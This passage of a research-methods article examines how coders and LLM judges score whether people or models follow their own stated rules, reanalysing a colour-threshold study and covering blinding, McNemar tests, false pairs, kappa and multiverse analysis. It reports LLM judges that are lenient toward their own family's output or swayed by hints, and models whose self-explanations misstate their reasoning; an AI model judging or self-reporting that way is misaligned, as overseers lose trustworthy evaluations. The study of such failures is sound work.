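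A fourth condition could state that the second transcript belongs to another agent. If a judge still interpreted the rule to fit that transcript, charity could not justify the reading. This could well happen, since in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) the facts and recorded outcomes of other people's cases both shifted a model's decisions, in opposite directions.

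None of the studies in this section ran such an experiment. It would be cheap compared with research using human coders, since 50 rules, three conditions and ten repeats come to 1,500 calls. It would also be cleaner, because a model can return to the first condition with no memory of the transcript, which a person who has seen it cannot do.

### Separate calls and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to interpret the rule and classify the behaviour in separate calls that share nothing. The best evidence for it comes from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They then tried several ways of getting the models to disregard that information, and measured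 how far each answer was from the one the model gave when it hadn't seen the information.

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from the blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 |
| Read a version without them, in the same conversation | 7.25 |

The distances are in log-odds, where 0.7 corresponds to doubling the odds of "yes". Every instruction moved GPT-4.1 further from its blind answer, although some reduced its average bias towards particular groups. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Telling a judge to interpret the rule as if it had not seen the transcript could therefore be worse than giving no such instruction. A new call that leaves out the transcript avoids the problem and costs very little.

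The experimenter, not the model, should prepare that call. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write the blinded prompts itself, 18 to 33 percent of them, depending on the instruction, still contained words such as "he" or "her". It also makes sense to give each rule its own call, because *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes verdicts on one criterion that shift with the other criteria in the same prompt. No one has measured how much separate calls change the reading of a stated rule. Mittal used separate calls but did not run a joint prompt for comparison.

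A second remedy is to make the judge interpret the rule before it receives the transcript. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so asking it to "first state what the rule requires" does not blind it if the transcript is already in the prompt. Brown and colleagues tried something similar with Sonnet 4.6, using a checklist that made the judge work out the requirements itself and cite evidence for each one while it could see both the note and the transcript. The checklist reduced harmful reversals only from 18 to 16 percent.

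A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews did much better, cutting harmful reversals to 5 percent, but it also cut helpful ones from 30 to 12 percent. Brown and colleagues conclude that judges should learn to weigh such information, and that hiding it would be a mistake. That is sensible advice for deciding whether an agent finished a task, where an expert's opinion is relevant evidence. It does not apply to interpreting a stated rule, because the interpretation will be used to test the behaviour.

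If the judge writes down its reading of the rule first, the experimenter can show it the transcript in the same conversation or in a new one. Using the same conversation might help the judge keep to its reading, since earlier scores strongly influence later ones, but it might also let the judge reinterpret its own words. No study has directly tested either effect. The choice matters little with a prediction table, because a program can compare the predictions with the transcript.

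Removing the agent's justification eliminates one source of fitted readings. In the invented prompt, the judge would no longer see the claim that one late payment is not a history, but it would still see the approval and could arrive at the same reading unaided. The experiment by Yan and colleagues does not measure how much removal helps, because it hid the tool outputs and kept the agent's account. Removal can also discard facts. If the explanation says that the bank lost the payment, that fact belongs in the case file, where the rule coder can see it without learning what the agent decided.

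The last remedy is to use a different model for each role. In the coding test by Khullar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5 with an AUC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as Sonnet's own, so changing the model removed the self-leniency. A fresh conversation worked equally well, however, and using a different model does not protect against hints, since the expert's note swayed all four of Brown and colleagues' judges.

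A different model may be more useful for the interpretation itself. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that the content of the scoring criteria affected a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge model did, and warns that criteria revised by a model from the family under test can take on that family's standard. A model that shares the speaker's habits may fill the gaps in a rule the way the speaker would, which could raise the score even when the interpretation is blind. Whether this happens with stated rules is an open question. An experimenter could test it by having two models fill in the prediction table, one from the speaker's family and one from another, and checking whether the speaker scores higher with its own family's table.

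## Reading people's rules and machines' rules by the same standard

A language model may be generous when it reads rules stated by models in its own family, and researchers may be generous when they read rules stated by people. They may see an understandable slip when a person breaks a stated rule, but a lack of self-knowledge when a model does. Nemitz and colleagues gave people and models the same colour task and concluded that people follow their stated rules and models don't. Each rule was a single number, so readers can trace how the researchers came to judge the two groups differently.

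### What people and models did

Each person set a single threshold for "any object". Each person judged 90 drawings, of which 39 showed familiar objects in their typical colour, such as a red ant, 12 showed familiar objects in a wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and 39 showed plain shapes, such as a yellow pentagon. A program had coloured the drawings in small square patches, at 13 levels of coverage from 0 to 100 percent.

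The five models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers asked the models for their rules in four ways. A model stated its rule and named the colour in one reply, stated its rule after seeing the drawing but before naming the colour, named the colour before stating its rule, or stated its rule before seeing any drawing. The main results average over all four.

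People who stated their threshold first put it at 60 percent coverage on average, but they switched from "white" to the colour word at about 33 percent. Between those two levels, they mostly gave the colour word even though their stated rule required "white". Faithfulness was lowest, at about 30 percent, for half-coloured drawings.

The most prominent result for the models is that GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60 percent of cases on objects in their typical colour. This figure probably describes only the worst levels of coverage. Nemitz and colleagues also report that the model's faithfulness was about 40 percent at its lowest and near 100 percent for blank and fully coloured drawings, so it can't have broken its rule in 60 percent of cases overall. At the level of coverage where people did worst, they broke their own stated rules about 70 percent of the time.

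One can also roughly compare the groups across all 13 levels. Someone who states a threshold of 60 percent but switches at 33 breaks the rule at 40, 50 and 55 percent coverage, or 3 of the 13 levels (23 percent). For each model, the researchers calculated how far, on average, the probability of a colour answer departed from what the stated threshold required.

| Model | Typical colour | Wrong colour | Shapes |
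|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

The 23 percent figure is for an imaginary average person, and real participants varied a lot. Still, it suggests that people followed the numbers they stated about as well as GPT-5 did on familiar objects, worse than four of the five models did on shapes, and much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 did on anything.

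### Where the reading enters

The researchers scored the models only against stated thresholds, but scored people against both stated thresholds and thresholds derived from their own answers. With the derived thresholds, people's faithfulness stayed above 80 percent at every level of coverage, and the claim that people are faithful is based on this score.

Let X be the stated threshold, c the true coverage, ĉ the coverage as it looks to the speaker, and t the point at which the speaker's answers switch. Three readings of the rule then require the colour word under different conditions:

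$$\text{literal: } c \ge X \qquad\quad \text{perceptual: } \hat{c} \ge X \qquad\quad \text{fitted: } c \ge t$$

The perceptual reading is the charitable one, since people can't count pixels by eye. The fitted reading drops the number the speaker gave. Suppose a woman says her threshold for calling a drawing red is 60 percent, and a drawing that is 40 percent red looks half red to her. If she calls it red, she breaks her rule on both the literal and perceptual readings and is faithful to it only on the fitted one.

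That score is circular because t comes from the answers under test. Suppose the researchers fit one threshold to a whole group, and the share of colour answers, p, rises with coverage. The best threshold is where p passes one half. Below it the share of matching answers is 1 − p, and above it the share is p, so it is never less than 50 percent. This holds whatever threshold people stated, and even if they stated none. The 80 percent figure therefore shows that people's answers switch fairly sharply at some point. The measure is called "empirical consistency" in one of the paper's captions, which is a better name for it than faithfulness.

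Nobody fitted thresholds to the models' answers, but the published results suggest roughly where they would fall. GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen labelled most familiar objects with the colour once 10 percent of the drawing was coloured. Their fitted thresholds for those objects would therefore be about 10 percent or lower, and at least half of their answers would match those thresholds at every level of colouring. In the published example, a model gives a threshold of 50 percent, identifies an apple as mostly white, and still labels it red. Many answers like that would count as faithful under a fitted threshold.

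The scoring rule also reads both groups' thresholds as requiring "white" whenever coverage is below the threshold. But if an apple must be 60 percent red to count as red, an apple that is 40 percent red isn't necessarily white. The question was about "any object" and "that color", so by the same rule an apple should be 60 percent white to count as white. On average, black or grey lines took up 34 percent of each object drawing. Once a tenth of such a drawing is coloured, only about 59 percent of it is white, so a 60 percent threshold requires neither answer when coverage is between about 10 and 60 percent. Shapes had fewer lines, so for them this range would begin at about 30 percent.

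The loan officer's rule had the same gap, since it covered whom she turned down but not whom she approved. Requiring "white" is a reasonable convention, because people had to choose between buttons for white and for the colour. However, most of the cases where people seem to break their rules fall in the range where the words alone require nothing.

### Does overestimation explain the gap?

Nemitz and colleagues justify the generous reading of people's rules by pointing out that people overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. They cite a 2004 study by Chan and Wang, in which people overestimated coverage by 10 to 20 percent even in simple displays. If a drawing that is 33 percent coloured looks 60 percent coloured, someone who states a threshold of 60 percent and switches at 33 percent is following her rule perfectly.

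People would have to overestimate by 27 percentage points for that to be the whole explanation. The table shows where answers should have switched if people overestimated by 10 or 20 points.

| When people stated the rule | Average stated threshold | Expected switch, 10 points over | Expected switch, 20 points over | Actual switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drawings | 60% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
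| After the drawings | 52% | 42% | 32% | 26% |

Overestimates of this size explain about 37 to 77 percent of the gap. They explain less if "10 to 20 percent" means a proportion of the true coverage, because someone who states 60 percent should then switch at 50 percent or later.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the spread of people's thresholds. In the group who stated their rule first, the standard deviation was 23 points. If the thresholds roughly followed a bell curve, about one person in five set a threshold above 80 percent. Yet nearly everyone gave the colour at 60 percent coverage. To be following their own rules, people with thresholds above 80 percent would have had to overestimate the coverage by more than 20 points.

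The researchers take the fact that most of the human mismatches occurred at 40 and 50 percent coverage as support for overestimation, but anyone who states 60 percent and switches at 33 will have mismatches between those numbers, whatever the cause. They also point out that the stated and fitted thresholds both fell when the question came last, which kept the ratio between them at roughly two to one. But the gap also stayed about the same, at 27 and 26 points, and two groups are too few to show whether the ratio or the gap is constant.

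Other explanations fit these answers too. People may think of the white parts of a line drawing as bare paper, so that red is the only colour in it. Someone could then sincerely believe that a real apple must be mostly red to be a red apple, and still press "red" for a drawing with a third of it coloured in. Or people may not know where their threshold lies and, when asked for a number on a slider, may pick something a little above half because it sounds reasonable.

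Asking people how much of each drawing was coloured would have helped separate these explanations, but apparently nobody did. Figures from other experiments are a weak substitute, because the error may depend on how the colour is laid out. *Influence of texture structure on the perception of color composition* (Wang et al., 2020) tested whether the scale and shape of a pattern change the mix of colours people perceive when the true percentages are the same. The drawings in the colour experiment were not simple displays, as they had scattered square patches between black lines. The other study that Nemitz and colleagues cite for the bias concerns a different judgement, how varied a set of colours and sizes is, which people overestimate.

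### The same excuse for the models

The researchers asked the models to estimate what percentage of an object's pixels were the colour in question. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were close to the true figures. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen systematically overestimated.

For those three models, the excuse of misperception is supported by direct evidence from the same kind of drawing, whereas the evidence for people comes from other people looking at other pictures. Yet only people were given that excuse. If GPT-5 states a threshold of 50 percent and calls an apple red when 40 percent of it is coloured, it has broken its rule on the literal reading, but it has followed the rule on the perceptual reading if it took the apple to be 55 percent red. The published scores don't show how often this happened, although the researchers appear to have the estimates needed to find out.

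One can defend some difference in treatment. Decades of research on perception give us reason to expect people to misjudge areas, independent of their answers in this experiment, much as we might have independent grounds to trust a friend's eyesight in Davidson's example of the ketch and the yawl. But that research only supports an allowance of the size it found, while the fitted threshold allows for whatever error is needed to fit people's answers.

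The excuse fails for GPT-5-mini, which estimated coverage well and still called mostly white objects by their typical colour. Its low score would probably change little under the perceptual reading. This is better evidence against GPT-5-mini than the comparison with people, but it doesn't show that the model had an accurate estimate when it named the colour, since models and people who can judge coverage when asked may not do so otherwise.

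Nemitz and colleagues report another difference between the groups: the models' faithfulness was lowest at coverage well below their stated thresholds. They conclude that the models were not just misjudging cases near the threshold. But people's mismatches also lay below their stated threshold, and a drawing that is 40 percent coloured is 20 points short of 60 percent. The researchers treat such cases as ambiguous for people. The groups differ in degree, and the difference is large only for some of the models.

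A formula scored the rules, so none of this came from a coder who knew which rules were human. The researchers introduced the charitable readings afterwards, when they explained the scores, so hiding each rule's author during scoring would have changed nothing.

### Evidence that doesn't need charity

The best argument for Nemitz and colleagues' conclusion comes from comparing each group with itself. They checked whether the models followed their rules less well on familiar objects in typical colours than on shapes, adjusting for the amount of ink in each drawing because the objects contained more lines. All five models were less faithful on the objects, by 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 25 for GPT-5, 29 for both GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 32 for Qwen. People were 2 points more faithful on the objects, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

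People treated all three kinds of drawing alike and the models didn't, and this contrast holds for any reading of "60 percent" that is applied consistently. If people see twice as much colour as there is, they presumably do so for ants and pentagons alike, so the error cancels out. The rule also covered "any object", so a speaker who applies one boundary to apples and another to pentagons breaks it whatever the number means.

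The size of the models' gaps is less certain, because the adjustment compares drawings with different coverage, and faithfulness varied a great deal with coverage. The adjustment multiplies a drawing's coverage by the share of the drawing that was ink before colouring, then compares objects and shapes with the same product. With average amounts of ink, an object that is 20 percent coloured is paired with a shape that is about 47 percent coloured. The earlier table of average errors avoids this problem because it covers all levels of coverage for each kind of drawing. In that table, every model still did worse on typical colours than on shapes, but the gaps were smaller, between 2 and 13 points.

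For the three models that overestimate, part of the effect could be perceptual if they overestimate more on apples than on pentagons. The cause is also uncertain. The researchers think that a model that recognises an object also recalls its usual colour, which then competes with what the picture shows. This explains why a mostly white apple becomes "red", but it explains less naturally why a mostly white strawberry becomes "blue". GPT-5's average error was almost the same for wrong colours as for shapes (15.8 and 15.4), which fits the typical-colour explanation. Qwen did nearly as badly with wrong colours as with typical ones, so something else about drawings of objects may have caused its errors.

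Blank drawings provide further evidence. GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen named a colour for 15 to 25 percent of uncoloured drawings of familiar objects, while people and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. No threshold above zero permits that answer, and no plausible error of perception explains it. The figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that faithfulness was near 100 percent for every model at zero coverage, so the exact rate may need checking. But if it is even roughly right, these three models sometimes based their answers on what they had learned about the object rather than on the picture.

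The experiment supports the claim that people apply a more uniform standard than most of these models. It leaves untested whether people know what that standard is, and that knowledge is what a faithfulness score is supposed to measure.

### Rules stated after the behaviour

A coder who has seen the behaviour may interpret a rule to match it, and a speaker who remembers her own behaviour can change the rule she states to match it. People who stated their threshold after the drawings put it 8 points lower, on average, than people who stated it before. The reported statistics imply that this comparison covers 147 of the 173 participants. One explanation is that those asked afterwards had noticed how often they used the colour word and lowered their threshold to match.

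But the timing of the question also changed the behaviour. People who had already stated a rule used the colour word less often at every level from 5 to 50 percent coverage, and their answers switched at 33 percent instead of 26. Nemitz and colleagues infer that these participants were trying to follow their rules, which is plausible, but being asked about percentages could also make someone stricter about using the word without giving them a rule to follow. Either way, the people asked last were describing different behaviour from the people asked first. If the people asked last did fit their rule to their answers, they did it badly, since their rule was no closer to what they had done and both groups were off by 26 or 27 points.

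The models' rules depended on the drawing they were shown. The table uses the researchers' fitted trend lines to show how many points a model's stated threshold rose between a blank drawing and a fully coloured one, for objects in typical colours.

| Model | Rule and colour in one reply | Drawing, then rule, then colour | Colour, then rule | Rule before any drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
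| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54 | 29 | 19 | 0 |

When a model stated its rule before seeing a drawing, the threshold had no connection with the coverage. In the other three conditions the threshold rose with coverage, by a trivial amount for the GPT models and by more than half the scale for Qwen in one condition. Naming the colour first made little difference or reduced the effect, so the drawing itself seems to matter more than the model's own answer. An experimenter who asks for the rule before the answer would therefore still miss most of the problem unless the model also states the rule before it sees the case.

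An apple that was 10 percent red shows how much the rule can change. The researchers print what Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful of the five models, did with it in each condition.

| Order | Stated threshold | Its estimate of the red area | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and colour in one reply | 30% | none reported | red |
| Drawing, then rule, then colour | 30% | 15–25% | red |
| Colour, then rule | 75% | 10–15% | white |
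| Rule before any drawing | 65% | 30–40% | white |

In the second row, the model breaks its rule even by its own estimate, so the perceptual reading can't explain the violation. In the third, the model first answered "white" and then chose a threshold far above the coverage, calling 75 percent an industry standard. The estimates also differ by a factor of about three, although this model was accurate when the researchers asked only about coverage. An estimate that a model gives while explaining its answer may be part of the explanation, and is poor evidence of what the model saw.

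This also biases the published comparison in the models' favour. A person had one number to cover 90 drawings, while in most conditions a model could produce a new rule for each drawing. Several models still broke the rules they had just made.

### A fair comparison

The table sets out which lowest scores exist for each group under each reading.

| Reading | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold, true coverage | about 30% | about 40% for GPT-5-mini, about 20% for Qwen |
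| Stated threshold, speaker's own estimate of coverage | no estimates | estimates exist, no scores |
| Threshold fitted to the answers | above 80% | no scores |

For a fair comparison, researchers would fill in all six cells and decide beforehand which row measures faithfulness. The second row is the best candidate because it allows for errors of perception in both groups and keeps the number each speaker stated. The third row belongs in the report only as a measure of consistency.

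The second row needs each participant's own estimates, because an average correction would be too large for people who judge coverage accurately and too small for those who judge it badly. The estimates should come from separate drawings with the same levels of coverage. Otherwise, someone who has just called an apple red may report a larger red area to justify the answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done when it explained itself. For models, asking in a new conversation serves the same purpose.

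People and models should state their rule at the same point in the experiment, ideally before they see any drawing, and that one rule should then apply to every drawing. People remember the number they chose, so the model's rule should stay in its conversation. To study the effect of asking for the rule last, the experimenter could show a model a series of drawings and then ask for one threshold, as happened with people.

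People and models should also be given the same wording. People said at what point they would personally call an object a given colour. In the printed examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to derive a rule for determining the colour of an object in an image. That sounds like a request for a good method, so an answer about industry standards is fair, even though it may not describe how the model itself would decide.

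Small changes of wording can matter more than timing. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a study published on a personal website without peer review, had two Claude models estimate quantities such as the population of Senegal after reading a misleading figure. When asked what *could* bias the estimate, the models named the figure almost every time, whether they answered before or after estimating. They named it 9 percent of the time before and 5 percent after when asked what had *actually* changed the estimate.

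People and machines should also have the same response options, including "neither". A person with a threshold of 60 percent could then say that an apple that is half red and half white is neither red nor white, as her rule implies if it also applies to white.

If people's estimates for a drawing that is 33 percent coloured average about 60 percent, Nemitz and colleagues are right and people know their thresholds well. If the estimates average 45 percent, more than half the gap remains. The researchers would then have to call this remainder unfaithfulness in people, as they do in models, or find an explanation they would accept for both.

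The existing data could show whether people know anything about their own thresholds. The stated numbers varied widely, even among people who had seen the same drawings. If people know roughly where they draw the line, those who state higher thresholds should switch to the colour word later, even if everyone overestimates coverage by a factor of two. A correlation between stated thresholds and switching points across individuals would test this, ideally calculated separately for the people who stated their rule first. The two groups' average thresholds can't test it, because they would be the same if the stated numbers were shuffled within each group.

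## Checking for contamination and reporting the result

If the coders in a finished study could see the behaviour when they read the rules, researchers can still check their verdicts. New coders can go through a sample of the same rules, cases and decisions, and the original coders' notes may show how they reached their verdicts.

### Recoding a sample blind

Suppose 100 loan officers each stated a rule and decided on the same applications. The original coders saw everything, including the decisions, and judged that 78 officers had followed their rules. New coders fill in prediction tables without seeing the decisions, and a program counts a rule as followed if at least 90 percent of the predictions match the decisions. By this method, 62 officers followed their rules.

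| | Blinded: followed | Blinded: broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unblinded: followed | 59 | 19 | 78 |
| Unblinded: broken | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

McNemar's test asks whether two ways of judging the same items would, in the long run, say "followed" equally often. The 78 rules on which the verdicts agree say nothing about which method is more lenient, so the test uses only the other 22. Let b be the number of rules that only the unblinded coders called followed (19) and c the number that only the blinded coders did (3). If neither method were more lenient, each of these rules would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Then b would have an average of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4, and dividing its squared distance from the average by the variance gives

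$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(19-3)^2}{22} \approx 11.6$$

Values above 3.84 occur about 5 percent of the time by chance, and values above 11.6 less than once in a thousand times.

The version of the test matters when there are few disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example with 21 children who had stem cell transplants, in which eight verdicts changed, seven in the same direction. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact test, which adds up coin-toss probabilities and is the traditional choice for small samples, gives 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues found the exact test too cautious and recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.039 here. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p version's false alarm rate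 never exceeded the intended 5 percent. For the 100 loan officers, all three versions give p-values below 0.001.

A small sample can easily miss contamination. If the experimenter recoded only 25 rules, they would typically find five or six disagreements, and even if there were five and all went in the same direction, the exact p-value would be 0.06. The experimenter would need to recode about 65 rules to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one in the example.

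The statistic also doesn't measure how large the contamination is. When Young compared two classifiers on hints about the grader, a gap of only 2.9 points gave a statistic of 12.7, because there were 2,829 traces. The experimenter should therefore report the gap, which for the loan officers is 16 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 25. The experimenter should also report both b and c, because if coders were generous to 20 officers and harsh to another 20, the statistic would be zero although 40 verdicts had changed.

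A significant result shows that the two groups of coders differ, but knowledge of the decisions may not be the reason. The new coders may be stricter people, or filling in a prediction table may make anyone stricter than giving an overall verdict. To rule out these explanations, the experimenter can recruit the new coders together, give them all the same form, and let a random half see the decisions. The test should also treat each rule, rather than each case, as one item. One change in the reading of "a history" can reverse the verdict on six applicants, and counting those as six independent disagreements would exaggerate the evidence.

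### False pairs

A *false pair* combines one participant's rule with another participant's decisions on the same cases. The experimenter mixes false pairs with true ones and has coders judge them all without telling them which are which. If coders often find that officers followed rules someone else wrote, generous reading alone may explain the agreement between rules and decisions.

But officers at the same bank also decide many applications alike, so some of the agreement would appear under any reading. Suppose a fixed reading of an officer's rule matches her own decisions in a share s of cases, and she and a colleague make the same decision in a share a of cases. If the cases where she departs from her rule are unrelated to those where the two officers differ, the expected score of the false pair is

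$$s\,a + (1-s)(1-a)$$

When s is 0.9 and no generosity is involved, the false pair scores 82 percent if the officers agree on 90 percent of cases, and 50 percent if they agree on half.

With locked prediction tables, the experimenter can separate generosity from similarity, because nobody can adjust the tables to fit the decisions. In an invented continuation of the example, the experimenter scores 100 true pairs and 100 false pairs both ways.

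| Rules counted as followed | Own decisions | Another officer's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Coders who see the decisions | 78 | 55 |
| Locked prediction tables | 62 | 40 |

Forty false pairs pass even with locked tables because the officers are similar. The other 15 pass because of generous reading, so the original score was inflated. But the true pairs still do better than the false ones, by 23 rules with unblinded coders and by 22 with locked tables, so the rules do contain information about the particular officers who wrote them.

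When psychologists compare pairs of people, two profiles can be highly correlated just because both are close to the average, as *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* explains. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compares people's ratings of their own personality with someone else's ratings of them, for 4,115 pairs. The average correlation between the two profiles was 0.57, but it fell to 0.41 after the researchers removed what was typical of everybody.

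The result also depends on the questions asked. In *An exploratory study of perceived and actual similarity in extraversion*, 30 pairs of friends differed by 0.18 on extraversion, the same as 30 random pairs. In their attitudes to breaking the law, the friends differed by 0.10 and the random pairs by 0.21. Similarly, true and false pairs will be indistinguishable if every loan officer would decide the test cases the same way, so the experimenter needs some cases on which the officers differ.

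Choosing partners carefully and repeating the pairing also helps. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* compares real families with 1,000 random rearrangements that always matched sons with parents of sons and daughters with parents of daughters. An experimenter could likewise pair officers who turn down about the same share of applicants. A program with locked tables can score 1,000 rearrangements, but human coders can manage only a few. Mayne and colleagues used a similar control by testing explanations from other models. A model's own explanations kept their advantage even when the other models were stronger.

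People can tell true pairs from false ones in at least some kinds of text. In *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language*, Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues (2019) report ratings of matched and mismatched case formulations (therapists' written explanations of patients' problems). Matched formulations averaged 4.6 and mismatched ones 1.9, and all six raters rated the matched ones much higher. For the part about inferred mechanisms, which presumably takes more interpretation, the averages were 3.9 and 1.7.

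A high score for false pairs could be due to either the coder or the rule. A rule such as "I look at the whole picture" will fit almost anyone's decisions, even if the coder is careful. A coder who suspects that a pair is false may also read the rule more strictly than usual, which would make the coder's generosity look smaller than it is.

### Exceptions in the notes and identical rules

If coders kept notes, the experimenter can list every exception that appears in the notes but not in the rule. For example, a note might read, "Followed. Applicant had only four months of borrowing," when the officer's rule doesn't mention how long someone has been borrowing. The experimenter can then look for other applicants with equally short records. If the coder applied the exception to the applicant the officer turned down but not to three she approved, the coder fitted the reading to the officer's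 decisions.

Counting how many exceptions helped the officer is less informative. If she really makes allowances for hospital patients, an exception that the coder adds for them in good faith will also turn mismatches into matches. Even an exception that the coder applied to every case could have been fitted to her decisions, unless dated notes show that the coder thought of it before seeing them. Notes that record no exceptions are weak evidence that the coding was uncontaminated, since the written reasons of Katz's participants did not mention the details that had swayed them.

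Two participants sometimes state the same rule in the same words. If a coder counts one late payment as a "history" for the officer who turned such applicants down, but not for the officer who approved them, the wording cannot explain the difference. The coder may be inconsistent, so the experimenter needs to know how often a coder who has not seen the behaviour reads the same rule differently on two occasions. The difference may also be legitimate, for example if one officer deals with mortgages and the other with small overdrafts.

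Identical rules are rare in free text, but the experimenter can create duplicates by giving new coders the same rule with two different sets of decisions. Numerical rules, such as the thresholds in the colour experiment, often match naturally, though they leave less to interpret.

### Why agreement between coders is not enough

Researchers often defend their coding by reporting how well two coders agreed. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*,

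$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each gave the same number of "followed" verdicts as before but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two unblinded coders each judge that 78 of the 100 officers followed their rules, and they disagree about only four officers. Then pₒ is 0.96 and pₑ is 0.78² + 0.22², or about 0.66, so kappa is 0.88. On a popular scale, anything above 0.8 counts as almost perfect. But the blinded coders judged that only 62 officers followed their rules, and the kappa between their verdicts and the original ones is 0.49.

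Kappa corrects for agreement that arises because one verdict is common, but not for agreement that arises because the coders had the same information. If both coders know that the officer turned someone down over a single payment, both may look for an explanation and find the eleven-week delay. They then agree on a reading that neither would have chosen from the rule alone.

Contamination can raise kappa. Two blinded coders may disagree about whether one late payment counts as a history, but if they can see that the officer approved people with one late payment, both may conclude that it doesn't. A lower kappa after blinding is therefore no reason to return to unblinded coding, because it may be the first accurate indication of how unclear the rules are.

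Kappa can also be low when coders agree on most items, if nearly all the items get the same verdict. Young's two main classifiers agreed on slightly more traces with the "unethical" hint (82.3 percent) than with the grader hint (80.8 percent), but kappa was lower for the "unethical" hint (0.35) than for the grader hint (0.42). So a report should give the full table of verdicts along with kappa. It should also give kappa both between blinded coders and between blinded and unblinded ones.

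### What to report

To check a score, a reader needs to know how the coder read the rule and what the coder knew at the time. The example report below, on the loan officer with 20 applications, uses invented dates and the four readings worked out earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Literal score | 6 of 6 (100%), no prediction for 14 applicants |
| Charitable score | 18 of 20 (90%), a prediction for every applicant |
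| Range over the four admissible readings | 58% to 100% |
| Rule coder | read the rule and applications on 3 March, locked the table on 5 March, never saw the decisions |
| Response coder | read the decisions on 6 March, never saw the rule |
| Changes after locking | one entry copied into the wrong row, corrected by the rule coder on 7 March |

The dates matter because "coders were independent" could mean that they worked separately with the decisions in front of them.

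If a language model did the coding, the report should include the full prompts, the exact model version, the number of runs and the rule for combining their results. A summary such as "we asked a judge whether the agent followed its policy" leaves out whether the prompt contained the transcript or the agent's own justification. The report should also show which calls shared a conversation.

A reading is *admissible* if a competent reader could defend it from the rule and its context. The person who lists the readings should not have seen the behaviour, even if the study is already finished. The report should print the whole list with a score and a coverage figure for each reading, because a range of 58 to 100 percent alone would not show whether 35 of 36 readings give more than 90 percent.

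### Multiverse analysis

Reporting every admissible reading applies an idea from *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016). In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers repeat an analysis on every data set that could result from reasonable choices in preparing the data.

Steegen et al. demonstrated it on two studies by Durante and colleagues about fertility and women's religious and political views. Both compared days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17 to 25, the comparison Gelman and Loken had discussed. The first study had found that when fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). There were five reasonable definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate a woman's next period, three ways to classify relationships, and two decisions about whom to exclude, one with three options and the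 other with two. These choices made 180 combinations, 120 of which were internally consistent. The result was significant in seven of those 120. In the second study, it was significant in 88 of 210 combinations.

Some of the variation came from an ambiguous answer to the question about relationships, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. For social attitudes in the second study, the effect was nearly always significant if women who chose it counted as single and never significant if they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer answer option would have cut the number of data sets from 120 to 40 in the first study and from 210 to 70 in the second. Asking a loan officer how many late payments make a history also reduces the number of possible readings.

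They also argue that a multiverse analysis is still needed when an analysis is planned in advance or done blind, because the result still comes from a single combination of choices. A prediction table with only one column has the same limitation. Locking it prevents contamination, but another equally blind coder might have locked a different reading and obtained a different score.

The comparison has limits. There may be no correct way to divide a menstrual cycle into fertile and infertile days, but an officer usually means something by "a history". The range of scores shows how unsure the researcher is about what the officer meant, and the officer may be able to settle it. Choosing which readings to include also takes judgement. Steegen et al. want researchers to include all plausible options, not just the best ones, unless one is clearly the most appropriate. Short et al. (2026) observe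 in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that analytic choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. A researcher who dislikes a result could add far-fetched readings until the range covers everything.

Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values across all the data sets as one possible summary. Averaging scores across readings would be less sensible. The loan officer's four scores average 80 percent, but that figure would change if the researcher added two more thresholds for late payments, even though we would have learned nothing new about her. The highest score would be an even worse choice for the main result, since even someone who decides by coin toss does well on the best of several readings.

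### When the two scores disagree

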